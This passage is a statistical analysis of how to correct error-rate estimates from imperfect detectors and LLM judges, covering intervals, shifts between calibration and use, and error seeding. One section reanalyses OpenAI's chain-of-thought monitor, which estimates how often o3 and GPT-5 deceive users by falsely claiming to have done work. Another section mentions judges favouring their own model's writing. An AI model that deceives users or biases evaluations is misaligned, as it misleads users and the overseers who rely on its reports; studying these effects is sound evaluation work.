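A developer who can choose how many examples of each kind to label should spend most of the effort on the rate that contributes most uncertainty. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this. In the notation used here, it is

m₁ / m₀ ≈ [p / (1 − p)] · √[(1 − c) / f].

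A pilot of, say, ten examples of each kind gives the rough values of c and f that the rule needs. For the company, the rule gives a ratio of wrong to correct answers of about 0.065. With 1,100 labels, that means 67 wrong answers and 1,033 correct ones, and the interval is plus or minus 0.69 points. The set of 100 wrong and 1,000 correct answers gives an interval about as narrow. An even split of 550 and 550 would have widened it to plus or minus 0.93 points. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the rule also gave shorter intervals than an even split.

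Evidence from antibody surveys supports this. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* simulated surveys of 10,000 people and found that intervals narrowed as the number of known negative samples rose from 100 to 300 and then 1,000. The improvement mattered most where infection was rare.

However, the rule minimises the width of the interval, which hardly reflects any error in the catch rate. Solving the variance formula directly, without the approximations behind the rule, would assign even fewer of the 1,100 labels to errors, about 36. If the detector caught 32 of those 36, the 95% interval for its catch rate would run from 74% to 97%, and there would be too few errors to compare one type with another. A developer who doubts that the catch rate will carry over has good reason to label more errors than the rule recommends.

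The correction formula also doesn't use the share of errors in the calibration set. If that set is a random sample of the target population, this share is already an estimate of the error rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that methods that use this share are more precise in large samples. The company can't use these methods if it chose how many errors the calibration set contains.

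### How often the intervals contain the truth

An interval's coverage is the percentage of repeated studies in which it contains the true value, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage. Lee and colleagues checked this in simulations with 1,000 target outputs, 200 or 500 calibration examples and true accuracies from zero to 100%. An interval around the judge's uncorrected score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracies where the two kinds of mistake cancelled out. Their corrected interval had coverage close to 95% throughout. On the human preference data for the six chatbots, its coverage was between 95% and 99%, although the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

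Lang and Reiczigel proposed a slightly modified version of the plain interval in 2014. It adds one flagged and one unflagged example to each calibration group, and about two of each to the target outputs, before applying the variance formula. With these additions, the company's catch rate becomes 91 out of 102, its false alarm rate becomes 11 out of 1,002, and the interval moves from 0.4–1.8% to 0.3–1.8%.

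Flor and colleagues compared this interval with older ones on their simulated datasets. The plain interval contained the true value too rarely, as did the intervals from several methods that treat the catch rate and false alarm rate as known exactly. The Lang–Reiczigel interval and a Bayesian one contained it near 95% of the time.

Neither set of simulations covers rare errors and accurate detectors well. Lee and colleagues never simulated a false alarm rate below 10%. Flor and colleagues drew false alarm rates evenly from zero to 40% and disease rates evenly from zero to 100%, so hardly any of their cases resembled the company's. A direct calculation for the company's numbers is reassuring. If the true rates equal the measured ones, the plain interval has coverage of about 93% and the adjusted one about 96%.

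### Perfect scores

The plain variance formula understates the uncertainty when a detector makes no mistakes in calibration. If it catches 100 of 100 errors, c(1 − c) is zero, so the formula gives the catch rate no uncertainty. But a detector with a true catch rate of 97% would catch all 100 about 5% of the time, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is 0.048. A perfect score on 100 errors therefore shows only that the catch rate is at least 97%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is at least 99% would take at least 299 errors, all caught. After m examples without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on the mistake rate is about 3/m.

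When errors are rare, a perfect measured catch rate does little harm to the error-rate estimate. The company would estimate 1.01% using a catch rate of 100% and 1.04% using 97%. A perfect record on correct outputs can distort the estimate far more. Suppose the company had labelled only 100 correct answers. With a true false alarm rate of 1%, the detector would have a 37% chance of flagging none of them. The company would then estimate an error rate of 2.2%, twice the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow interval of plus or minus 0.2 points. Zero false alarms in 100 is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 3%, which is more than enough to explain all 2,000 flags. The adjusted interval reflects this uncertainty much better, running from zero to 3.2%.

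### Clustered examples

All these formulas treat every example as independent evidence. Calibration examples often aren't independent, because several come from the same conversation, document or task, or are variations of one original. If the detector misclassifies one, it will probably misclassify others from the same source too.

Survey statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of examples in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between examples in the same cluster. Suppose the company's 1,000 correct answers came from 50 conversations of 20 answers each, and the correlation between false alarms in the same conversation is 0.2. The divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 1,000 answers carry about as much information as 208 independent ones. The company's interval would grow from plus or minus 0.7 points to plus or minus 1.5 points and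 would include zero. If the answers in each conversation were near-copies that the detector always treated alike, the 1,000 answers would count as only 50 independent ones.

Another way to handle clustering is to resample whole clusters. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew its pairs of review comments from 82 papers. To get an interval, the researchers ran 10,000 rounds, each time drawing 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculating the share of pairs that the judge labelled similar. In each round they also drew a new catch rate and false alarm rate, based on the 61 of 70 similar pairs that the judge had labelled correctly and the 3 of 94 different pairs that it had wrongly labelled similar. This accounts for clustering among the target pairs, but it treats the 164 calibration pairs as independent, so the interval is too narrow if several of those came from the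 same paper. *ScopeBench* likewise resamples whole tasks for its uncorrected estimate.

### What the interval leaves out

The variance formula accounts for chance variation in three samples, but not for a difference between the detector's rates on the calibration inputs and on the target inputs. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate stays unbiased when errors become more or less common, but only if those rates stay the same.

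*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses the correction to compare two versions of an evaluation, applying detector rates from an audit of 288 examples to a target set of 300 others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −15 to +20 points. A larger audit would narrow that interval, as the paper notes, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the audited and target examples are alike.

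With calibration sets from several settings, one can estimate how much the rates vary and include that variation in the interval. Gelman and Carpenter did this for the Santa Clara data, using 13 studies of the antibody test's false alarm rate and three of its catch rate. The top of the 95% interval for the infection rate rose from 1.8% to 16%. This time the catch rate widened the interval, because three studies were too few to rule out that the test had missed most infections in Santa Clara. To get a usable interval, from 0.1% to 2.1%, they had to assume that the rates of such tests vary only modestly between studies. The company has only one calibration set, so it cannot estimate from its data how much its detector's rates vary between settings.

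## Which changes between calibration and use does the correction survive?

Sampling error aside, the correction formula gives the right error rate if the detector's catch rate and false alarm rate are the same on the target inputs as on the calibration set. The formula is designed to handle only a change in how often errors occur, but the mix of errors or the false alarm rate may also change, or the developer may replace the model that the detector checks.

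The company with the customer-service assistant measured a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and 1.12% of the assistant's answers were wrong. The table shows what the formula would give after each kind of change if the company kept using its measured rates.

| Change | Example | True error rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become more frequent | 5% of answers are now wrong | 5.00% | 5.00% |
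| The error mix changes | Missing warnings grow from a tenth of the errors to half, so the catch rate drops to 66% | 1.12% | 0.82% |
| The false alarm rate changes | It rises from 1% to 1.5% | 1.12% | 1.68% |
| A new model replaces the old one | It makes fewer errors, but the catch rate is 66% and the false alarm rate 1.5% | 0.60% | 1.00% |

The new model makes just over half as many errors as the old one, but the company would see an improvement of only about a tenth.

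The size of the mistake follows from a short calculation. Let c and f be the detector's true rates on the target outputs, and c′ and f′ the rates from the calibration set. Then

estimate − θ = [θ(c − c′) + (1 − θ)(f − f′)] / (c′ − f′).

Fiedler derives an equivalent expression for accuracy. It doesn't include the calibration set's error rate, so that rate can differ from θ by any amount without affecting the correction. When errors are rare, a one-point mismatch in the false alarm rate matters far more than one in the catch rate, as with sampling error, but catch rates can be wrong by much more than a point.

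The correction assumes that the detector stays the same, so a new judge needs its own calibration, even for the same task. Chen and colleagues had several judges compare answers from Claude 4 with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and estimated Youden's J at 0.43 for one judge and 0.14 for another.

### When errors become more or less frequent

In a *frequency shift*, called label shift in machine learning, errors become more or less common while the catch rate and the false alarm rate stay the same. Lee and colleagues compared five estimators under a simulated frequency shift. Half of the target answers were correct, while the share of correct answers in the calibration set varied from 25% to 75%. Only the correction formula was unbiased across that range.

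The judge in the main simulations has a catch rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 10%. The table applies the five formulas to this judge at the two extremes, with a true error rate of 50% in both columns.

| Estimator | What it holds fixed | Estimate if 75% of the calibration set is wrong | Estimate if 25% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected flag rate | Nothing from calibration; it takes the flag rate to be the error rate | 40% | 40% |
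| Calibration set alone | The error rate | 75% | 25% |
| Difference estimator, used in prediction-powered inference | The gap between the error rate and the flag rate | 60% | 40% |
| Conditional calibration | Precision, and the error rate among unflagged outputs | 68% | 34% |
| Correction formula | The catch rate and the false alarm rate | 50% | 50% |

Precision rises as errors become more common, so an estimator that holds precision fixed gives an answer too close to the calibration set's error rate. With the company's calibration set, which has a 9.1% error rate, conditional calibration would estimate the assistant's error rate at 2.8%, two and a half times the true rate.

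A developer can ensure that only the frequency of errors changes by sampling wrong and correct answers separately. If the company draws 500 answers at random from the assistant's wrong answers and 5,000 from its correct ones, the rates at which the detector flags each group also apply to the assistant's ordinary output. A shift that happens by itself rarely changes only the frequency of errors. That would require every type of error to become more common in the same proportion and correct answers to stay as easy to recognise as before.

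Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of constant rates on the grounds that evaluators normally use the same judge and prompting strategy on both sets. That keeps the detector the same, but its rates also depend on its inputs. They acknowledge that response length, style or type of prompt may affect the judge differently in the two sets. For such cases they suggest measuring the rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group with its own rates and combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* extends its method similarly.

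Suppose the company's detector wrongly flags 0.5% of correct short answers and 1.5% of correct long ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of each gives a false alarm rate of 1%. If four-fifths of the unchecked answers are long, their false alarm rate is actually 1.3%, and the usual correction overstates the error rate by about 0.3 points. Correcting short and long answers separately removes this bias. The company can do this for length, which it can see, but not for types of error, because it doesn't know which type, if any, an unchecked answer contains.

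### Deception flags for o3 and GPT-5

Some figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) depend heavily on which rate one holds fixed. OpenAI ran a monitor over a large set of conversations representative of real use to estimate how often its models deceive users, for instance by claiming to have done something they hadn't. The monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it answers. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier model, and about 2.1% of responses from GPT-5-thinking, the reasoning model in the GPT-5 system.

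OpenAI also estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall, or catch rate, at 84%. It measured both on "an internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations", but didn't say which model produced the conversations or what share of them were deceptive.

Suppose the dataset was a random sample of o3's traffic. Then 81% of the flags on o3, or 3.9% of all its responses, were real deceptions. Those are 84% of the total, so o3's deception rate was 4.6%. The other flags, 0.9% of all responses, were false alarms among the honest 95.4%, which makes the false alarm rate just under 1%. There are then two ways to carry the monitor's performance over to GPT-5-thinking:

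| Assumption | o3 | GPT-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags taken at face value | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Same precision and catch rate for both models | 4.6% | 2.0% | 56% |
| Same false alarm rate and catch rate for both models | 4.6% | 1.4% | 70% |

With a fixed false alarm rate, the monitor would raise nearly as many false alarms on GPT-5-thinking as on o3 but fewer flags overall, so its precision would drop from 81% to 55%. A fixed false alarm rate is the better assumption if GPT-5-thinking simply deceives less often than o3. Fixed precision would require false alarms to fall in proportion to real deceptions, and there is no obvious reason why they should.

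However, the dataset may have been very different from o3's traffic. Developers often test a monitor on roughly equal numbers of good and bad examples. If half of these conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a catch rate of 84% would imply a false alarm rate of about 20%, far more than the share of either model's responses that the monitor flagged. The dataset's false alarm rate can apply to GPT-5-thinking's traffic only if fewer than about 10% of the dataset's conversations were deceptive. Above that share, the false alarm rate would exceed the 2.1% of GPT-5-thinking's responses that the monitor flagged, and the formula would give a negative deception rate. The units may also differ, since the flag rates are based on responses and the dataset consists of conversations.

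### When the error mix changes

When the mix of errors changes, the catch rate changes too, even if the detector catches each type of error as well as before. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) explains why detectors of factual errors catch some types better than others. Some detectors look for signs of uncertainty, such as answers that vary between attempts. These work well when a model lacks a fact and guesses, but poorly when it has a firm but wrong association, because it then gives the same wrong answer every time. The most direct test for such errors is comparison with outside evidence. In experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, no family of detectors was best on all benchmarks. If a new model guesses less but has as many firm misconceptions, a detector based on uncertainty will catch a smaller share of its errors.

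Developers also change the mix of errors when they fix what a detector flags. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 80 of an easy type that the detector catches 90% of the time and 20 of a hard type that it catches 20% of the time. The detector catches 72 easy errors and 4 hard ones, so its catch rate is 76%. It misses 8 easy errors and 16 hard ones. If the developer removes the causes of the flagged errors, and new errors follow the mix of those the detector missed, one-third will be easy and two-thirds hard. The catch rate will then be 1/3 × 90% + 2/3 × 20%, or about 43%.

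More generally, the new catch rate is

c − V / (1 − c),

where V is the variance of the catch rates of the different types, weighted by the error mix. V is 0.078 in this example. It is never negative, so this kind of fix can't raise the catch rate, and leaves it unchanged only if the detector catches all types equally well. A second round of the same kind would reduce the catch rate from 43% to 24%.

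Using the old catch rate now makes the fix look better than it was. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms and the fix reduces the errors from 100 to 24. The detector flags about 10 of the remaining errors. Dividing by the old catch rate of 76% gives an estimate of about 14 remaining errors, so the developer would claim an 86% reduction when the true reduction is 76%.

How far the catch rate falls depends on the fix. If training eliminates the easy type entirely, including the errors that the detector missed, only hard errors remain and the catch rate is 20%. If training reduces both types in the same proportion, the catch rate stays at 76%. If the developer only corrects the flagged outputs one by one, the errors left in that batch are those the detector missed. Running the same detector over the batch again would find few or none of them, so a low flag count would be almost useless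 for estimating how many there are.

OpenAI's deception figures may include this effect. OpenAI trained GPT-5-thinking to admit failure in settings where earlier reasoning models had been especially deceptive, such as impossible coding tasks and broken tools. Compared with o3, deception became rarer in every category OpenAI measured except leaving out sources that the instructions require. The mix of deception types therefore changed, but the 84% catch rate is an average over many types. If the monitor caught only 60% of GPT-5-thinking's deceptions, with the same false alarm rate as before, the estimated deception rate would be 1.9% instead of 1.4%, and the reduction from o3 would be 58% instead of 70%.

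### When false alarms differ between two versions

A detector's false alarm rate can change when a model's correct outputs look different, for instance when a new prompt makes them longer. This matters most when a developer compares two versions of a system, because their error rates often differ by only a few percentage points.

Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, studies companies that release a change based on automated tests alone, without first trying it on a random group of users. If a judge is equally accurate on both versions, it multiplies the difference between their error rates by J (its catch rate minus its false-flag rate), but the better version still gets the better score. A small difference in accuracy between versions can reverse the order. In one example, a change reduces a system's error rate from 37% to 35%. The judge catches 95% of the errors in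 both versions, but it wrongly flags 10% of the old version's correct outputs and 13% of the new version's. Its flag rate rises from 41.45% to 41.70%, so an improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points. Testing on more tasks would measure the flag rates more precisely but would not correct the reversal.

One known cause of such differences is that language models tend to rate their own writing higher when they act as judges. A judge may therefore be more lenient towards a version built on its own model.

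Schultzberg also shows that the distortion can't exceed the larger of the two differences in the judge's rates. If neither rate differs by more than 3 points between the versions, a measured difference of more than 3 points has the right sign. But establishing such a limit takes a lot of labelling. If false alarm rates are around 10%, people would have to check about 870 correct outputs from each version to measure the difference in false alarm rates to within 3 points.

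OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a suspected case. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI removed identifying details from users' conversations with the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking. It then had GPT-5.5 write a new final response to each conversation and labelled the responses automatically. The labels suggested that GPT-5.5 fabricates facts more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI cautioned that removing the details may cause false positives in this category, possibly at different rates for the two models.

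OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 Thinking rewrite its own final responses. The estimated rates differed from those in its real traffic even though the model was the same, so OpenAI concluded that its estimates probably have a meaningful bias. The same bias could also cause an increase in flags from one model to the next.

### When the detector checks a new model

Labelling is expensive, so a developer who has calibrated a judge on one model will want to reuse the judge's rates for the next. Fiedler tested this practice, called shared calibration, in simulations and on real exam questions.

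The simulations compared two models whose accuracy differed by 5 points, using a judge that was equally good at recognising correct and incorrect answers. In one series, J was 0.05 higher for the second model than for the first. This gap made the intervals from shared calibration miss the true difference too often, even when J was moderate, and more often as J fell. In another series, J was 0.3 for the first model and up to 0.3 higher for the second. At the largest gap, the corrected estimates had more bias and worse coverage than the judge's raw verdicts.

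In this symmetrical setting, applying the first model's rates to the second multiplies the distance between the second model's estimated accuracy and 50% by the second model's J divided by the first's. If J is 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, and the second model's true accuracy is 70%, its estimated accuracy will be 90%.

For the real test, Fiedler used MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, then read each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared calibration used only Qwen's labelled answers, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma 3 a new one whose answers nobody had labelled yet.

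The table shows Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected estimates:

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Qwen's rates used for both | Each model's own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
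| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.6 to +7.2) |
| Engineering, Mistral Large | +1.2 | +9.3 | +20.8 (+12.2 to +31.9) | −7.3 (−29.1 to +12.2) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen, but shared calibration put it 22 to 33 points behind, with intervals that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. J was about 0.3 lower for Gemma 3 than for Qwen with either judge. Most of this gap came from false alarms. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 1.2% of Qwen's correct answers and 25.4% of Gemma 3's, but its catch rates were fairly close, at 39.5% and 34.8%. The judges couldn't see the final answers, so they may have rejected correct answers from Gemma 3 that had weak or incomplete reasoning.

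Mistral Large flagged 30.1% of Gemma 3's biology answers. With Qwen's rates, the formula gives an error rate of

(0.301 − 0.012) / (0.395 − 0.012) ≈ 75%,

while the true rate was 23%. The expression for the mistake given earlier accounts for about 46 of the 52 points. The mismatch in false alarm rates adds 49 points, and the lower catch rate takes back 3. The rest is probably sampling noise.

Using Gemma 3's own rates avoided a confident wrong answer, but the result was not useful because J was so low that the interval for Gemma 3's accuracy ran from zero to 100%. Fiedler also tried PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, which needs labelled answers from each model. PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but it estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 5, and three of its four intervals excluded the true value.

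Checking J in advance would have exposed the problem in biology but not in maths, where J was moderate to good for both models and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. Shared calibration still put Gemma 3 significantly behind Qwen in maths, although the two models were practically equal. With Mistral Large as judge, the false alarm rate was 11.3% for Gemma 3 and 5.3% for Qwen, and the catch rates also differed by 6 points. These differences explain about 5 of the 7 points by which shared calibration understated Gemma 3's accuracy. The interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02, so it also included differences large enough to reverse a close comparison.

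J can also stay the same while the estimate goes badly wrong, because it doesn't change when both rates rise or fall by the same amount. If the company's catch rate and false alarm rate both rose by one point, J would still be 0.89, but the estimated error rate would be twice the true one. In engineering, Mistral Large caught 79.6% of Qwen's errors and 63.7% of Gemma 3's, and it wrongly flagged 35.0% and 29.5% of their correct answers. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but the lower catch rate and lower false alarm rate both made Gemma 3 look better. Shared calibration gave it a lead of 21 points when the true lead was about one. A developer should therefore compare the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately for each model, as well as J.

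A comparison between two models can be correct even when the estimate for each is wrong. In law, Mistral Large accepted 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were correct. The raw difference was almost exactly right because Mistral Large overestimated both models' accuracy by nearly the same amount.

A more sophisticated estimator can't avoid the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ reduces to the correction formula when it has to use one model's labels for another, because any method that does this must divide the difference in raw verdicts by J. The only real check is to label some of the new model's outputs, so sharing calibration between models saves less work than it seems to. Once a judge has proved stable across a set of models, a developer can more safely reuse its rates for later evaluations of those models.

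### Factual-error detectors on unfamiliar models

Public leaderboards that rank models by how often they invent facts usually rely on a single detector, so they depend on its rates being similar for all the models. So do many comparisons by developers. OpenAI used a language model with web access as a grader to count factual errors, and reported that GPT-5-thinking's rate was 65% lower than o3's. People agreed with the grader on 75% of claims. OpenAI checked the disagreements by hand and found that the grader tended to spot errors better than the people did. But we can't tell from a single agreement figure whether the grader was equally good on both models.

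Direct tests on new models have had mixed results. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to find invented names and other details. The researchers tested a probe trained on one model's text on text from others, across five models. AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct item, was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the original model.

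This is encouraging, but AUC measures how well a detector ranks outputs, while the correction formula uses the detector's catch and false alarm rates at a fixed threshold. Suppose the company's detector flags answers that score above a threshold, and the scores for correct and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal width. If a new model's style raised every score by half a standard deviation, AUC wouldn't change, but the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to 3.4% and the catch rate from 90% to 96%. Using the old rates, the company would estimate an error rate of 3.9% instead of 1.1%.

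*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reaches a much less optimistic conclusion about detectors that read internal activations. It examines transfer between datasets and tasks, and recommends tuning every detector on one dataset and testing it on another. It also recommends comparing detectors with naive classifiers that use only features of the training set, since a detector may have learned the peculiarities of its dataset instead of the signs of an error. A new model answering familiar questions may therefore be less of a problem than a familiar model doing a new task, although Fiedler's biology results show that this isn't always so, since both models answered the same questions.

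The correction can also fail when newer models make errors that are hard to detect. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) discusses FaithBench, a set of summaries by 10 language models from 8 families in which people marked the unsupported statements. The best detectors were only about 50% accurate on it. If half the summaries were bad, that accuracy would mean a J of about zero, which makes correction impossible. But FaithBench concentrates on challenging cases, so detectors should do better on a random sample of the same models' summaries.

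*HalluPeer* (2026) tests detectors of false statements in peer reviews of scientific papers. The researchers trained the detectors on errors that Qwen3-32B had inserted into reviews, and tested them on errors inserted by Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. The detectors' F1 score, which combines precision and catch rate, changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average on the first of three tasks, and generally by no more than 0.05 on the other two. However, the researchers gave all three models the same list of error types and the same procedure, so the test shows the effect of changing the model that inserts the errors, with little change in the error mix.

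They also ran the detectors on 1,161 real reviews from a different conference, in which people had found 20 errors. The detector with the best catch rate caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the error-free reviews, or about 252 of them. Even with that perfect catch rate, if the researchers had assumed a false alarm rate of 20%, about two points too low, the correction formula would have given an error rate of 4.3%, when the true rate was 1.7%.

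## Do catch rates on planted errors hold for natural errors?

Developers often assume that a detector catches natural errors, the ones a model or author makes unprompted, at the same rate as planted errors. Software engineers have made the same assumption since the 1970s and have tested it several times. Planted errors were easier to catch than natural ones in some comparisons, harder in others and about as easy in a few.

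### Error seeding

In 1972 Harlan Mills proposed a way to estimate how many bugs a program contains, now known as *error seeding*. Someone plants S bugs in the program. A tester who doesn't know where they are then finds s of them, along with n natural bugs. If both kinds are equally easy to find, the tester has found the same share of each, so the total number of natural bugs is about

nS / s.

The formula divides the number of natural bugs found by s / S, the catch rate on planted bugs. It has no term for false alarms because the tester confirms each bug.

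*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, considers a program with 80 natural bugs and 20 planted ones. If a tester finds 25 bugs and 6 of them are planted, the estimated number of natural bugs is 19 × 20 / 6, or about 63. If 5 of the 25 were planted, the estimate would be 80, the correct number, and if 4 were planted, it would be 105.

Planting more bugs reduces this noise, but it doesn't help if the two kinds differ in difficulty. With enough bugs of both kinds,

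estimated total / true total = catch rate on natural errors / catch rate on planted errors.

A tester who catches 60% of the planted bugs but only 40% of the natural ones will underestimate the total number of natural bugs by a third. If the planted bugs are harder to catch than the natural ones, the estimate will be too high. A developer who knows which kind is harder to catch can still use the estimate as a lower or upper bound.

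The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) compares estimating bugs from planted ones to counting fish. Wardens tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake. If anglers then catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged ones. The same tags can't be used to count the lake's trout unless trout and chub are equally easy to catch. Likewise, planted bugs can't be used to count natural bugs unless both are equally easy to find. The chapter calls the assumptions behind the estimate "troubling", but says a prediction with known weaknesses is still better than a guess.

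Mills's method is often used to estimate how many errors remain, and this number is much more sensitive to the catch rate than the estimated total is. Anthropic's command classifier, for example, missed 5.7% of synthetic cases but 17% of real ones. If it blocks 1,000 real cases, the synthetic miss rate implies that it let through about 60 more, while the real miss rate implies about 205. The first estimate of the total is 12% lower than the second, but the estimates of missed cases differ by a factor of more than three. Planting may explain only part of this gap, because the two sets also contain different kinds of action.

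One can avoid planting bugs by having two people debug the same program independently. The Air Force report credits this version to M. Hyman. If one person finds *a* bugs, the other finds *b*, and *m* bugs are on both lists, the estimated total is *ab* / *m*. All the bugs are natural, but they still have to be equally easy to find. Suppose a program has 50 easy bugs, which each person finds 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each finds 10% of the time. Each list will contain about 45 bugs, with 32 or 33 in common, so the estimate will be about 62 bugs when there are 100. It is too low because both people find most of the easy bugs and miss most of the hard ones. If the two use different techniques and so tend to find different bugs, the overlap can be small and the estimate too high.

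### A checker for mistakes in AI papers

*To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) provides all the data needed for an error-seeding estimate. The study used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, ICLR and TMLR, three leading machine learning venues. One GPT-5 call searched each paper, and another double-checked each finding and removed those it classified as false. This checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

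The researchers reviewed 316 of the flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. To measure the catch rate, they took five papers that members of the team had co-written, made three copies of each and planted six mistakes in every copy. The checker caught 60% of these 90 planted mistakes, averaged over three runs. Together the figures imply a total of

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper.

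Bianchi and colleagues don't make this calculation, but they call the number of flags a conservative estimate of the number of mistakes because the checker misses some. The estimate is conservative only if the checker catches less than about 83% of natural mistakes. Above that rate, false flags would outnumber missed mistakes.

The precision figure comes from 60 papers drawn at random from the approximately 27% of the 2,500 papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake, meaning one that might change results or mislead a reader. If precision were 70% on the other papers, the implied total would be about 5.8 instead of 6.5. Precision could also be higher on those papers, since minor slips such as a wrong figure number may be easier to identify reliably.

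The catch rate is less certain. If the 90 mistakes were independent, its 95% interval would be roughly 50% to 70%, which gives a total of 5.5 to 7.8 mistakes per paper. The true interval is probably wider, because the mistakes are clustered in only five papers.

### Reweighting by type of mistake

The planted mistakes may also come in a different mix from the natural ones. The checker sorts its flags into four categories, with 84% accuracy according to human reviewers, and its catch rate on planted mistakes varies between them. Dividing each category's share of the flags by its catch rate gives an estimate of the natural mix:

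| Category | Share of flags | Catch rate on planted mistakes | Implied share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths or formula | 54.0% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Text | 31.4% | 55.9% | 35% |
| Table or figure | 9.3% | 61.9% | 9% |
| Cross-reference | 5.3% | 53.8% | 6% |

This assumes that precision is the same in every category. With the implied mix, the overall catch rate is about 62% instead of 60%, and the total drops from 6.5 to 6.3 mistakes per paper. Weighting by the shares of flags is simpler and also gives 62%, but it slightly favours the categories the checker catches best. No mix of the four categories could move the catch rate outside the range from 53.8% to 66.7%, or the total outside 5.8 to 7.2.

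The small change is not evidence that planted and natural mistakes are equally hard to find, because reweighting changes only how much each category counts. Within each category, it still assumes that the checker catches natural mistakes at the same rate as planted ones. If the checker actually caught natural mistakes at half the planted rate in every category, the number of flags, the precision, the four planted catch rates and the reweighted 62% would all be the same, but there would be about 12.6 mistakes per paper.

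The catch rate on natural errors could be lower or higher than on planted ones. Natural errors in published papers have already escaped the authors and several reviewers, so the most obvious ones are probably gone. An author with a misconception may also repeat it consistently, whereas changing one formula in a finished paper makes it contradict the rest. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately made some planted errors difficult, so that finding them required knowledge of, for example, Wasserstein barycenters, a way of averaging probability distributions. Many natural errors are simple slips that nobody looked for.

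GPT-5 may also have memorized the five test papers, which appeared between 2021 and 2024. It flagged one of the 2,500 papers for overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold, although it had no search tool and the true size could only have come from its training. If it had also memorized the original versions of the five papers, it would have had an advantage in detecting changes to them. It might not have that advantage with an author's own mistake, since the memorized version would contain the mistake too.

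### The reported rise at NeurIPS

Bianchi and colleagues also report that mistakes are becoming more common. The average number of flags per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%. At ICLR it rose by 27% between 2018 and 2025. A trend may seem safer than a total, because a constant bias cancels out when one year is divided by another. But the bias has to be constant:

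true ratio = ratio of flags × (precision in 2025 / precision in 2021) × (catch rate in 2021 / catch rate in 2025).

The reported 55% is therefore the rise in actual mistakes only if precision and the catch rate both stayed the same, or changed in the same proportion. Fairly small changes could have a large effect:

| What changed between 2021 and 2025 | Rise in actual mistakes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% |
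| Catch rate rose from 55% to 65% | 31% |
| Precision fell from 90% to 75% | 29% |
| Both | About 10% |

The rise could also be larger than reported. If precision was 83% in 2021 and the number of false flags per paper stayed constant, real mistakes rose by about 66%.

The researchers ruled out longer files as the explanation for the rise in flags. NeurIPS began requiring appendices in the main file only in 2024–2025, so the checker had more pages to search in recent papers. But the average number of flags still rose when the researchers gave it only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper. A shift among the four categories is also unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the highest catch rate is only 1.24 times the lowest and the flags rose by a factor of 1.55.

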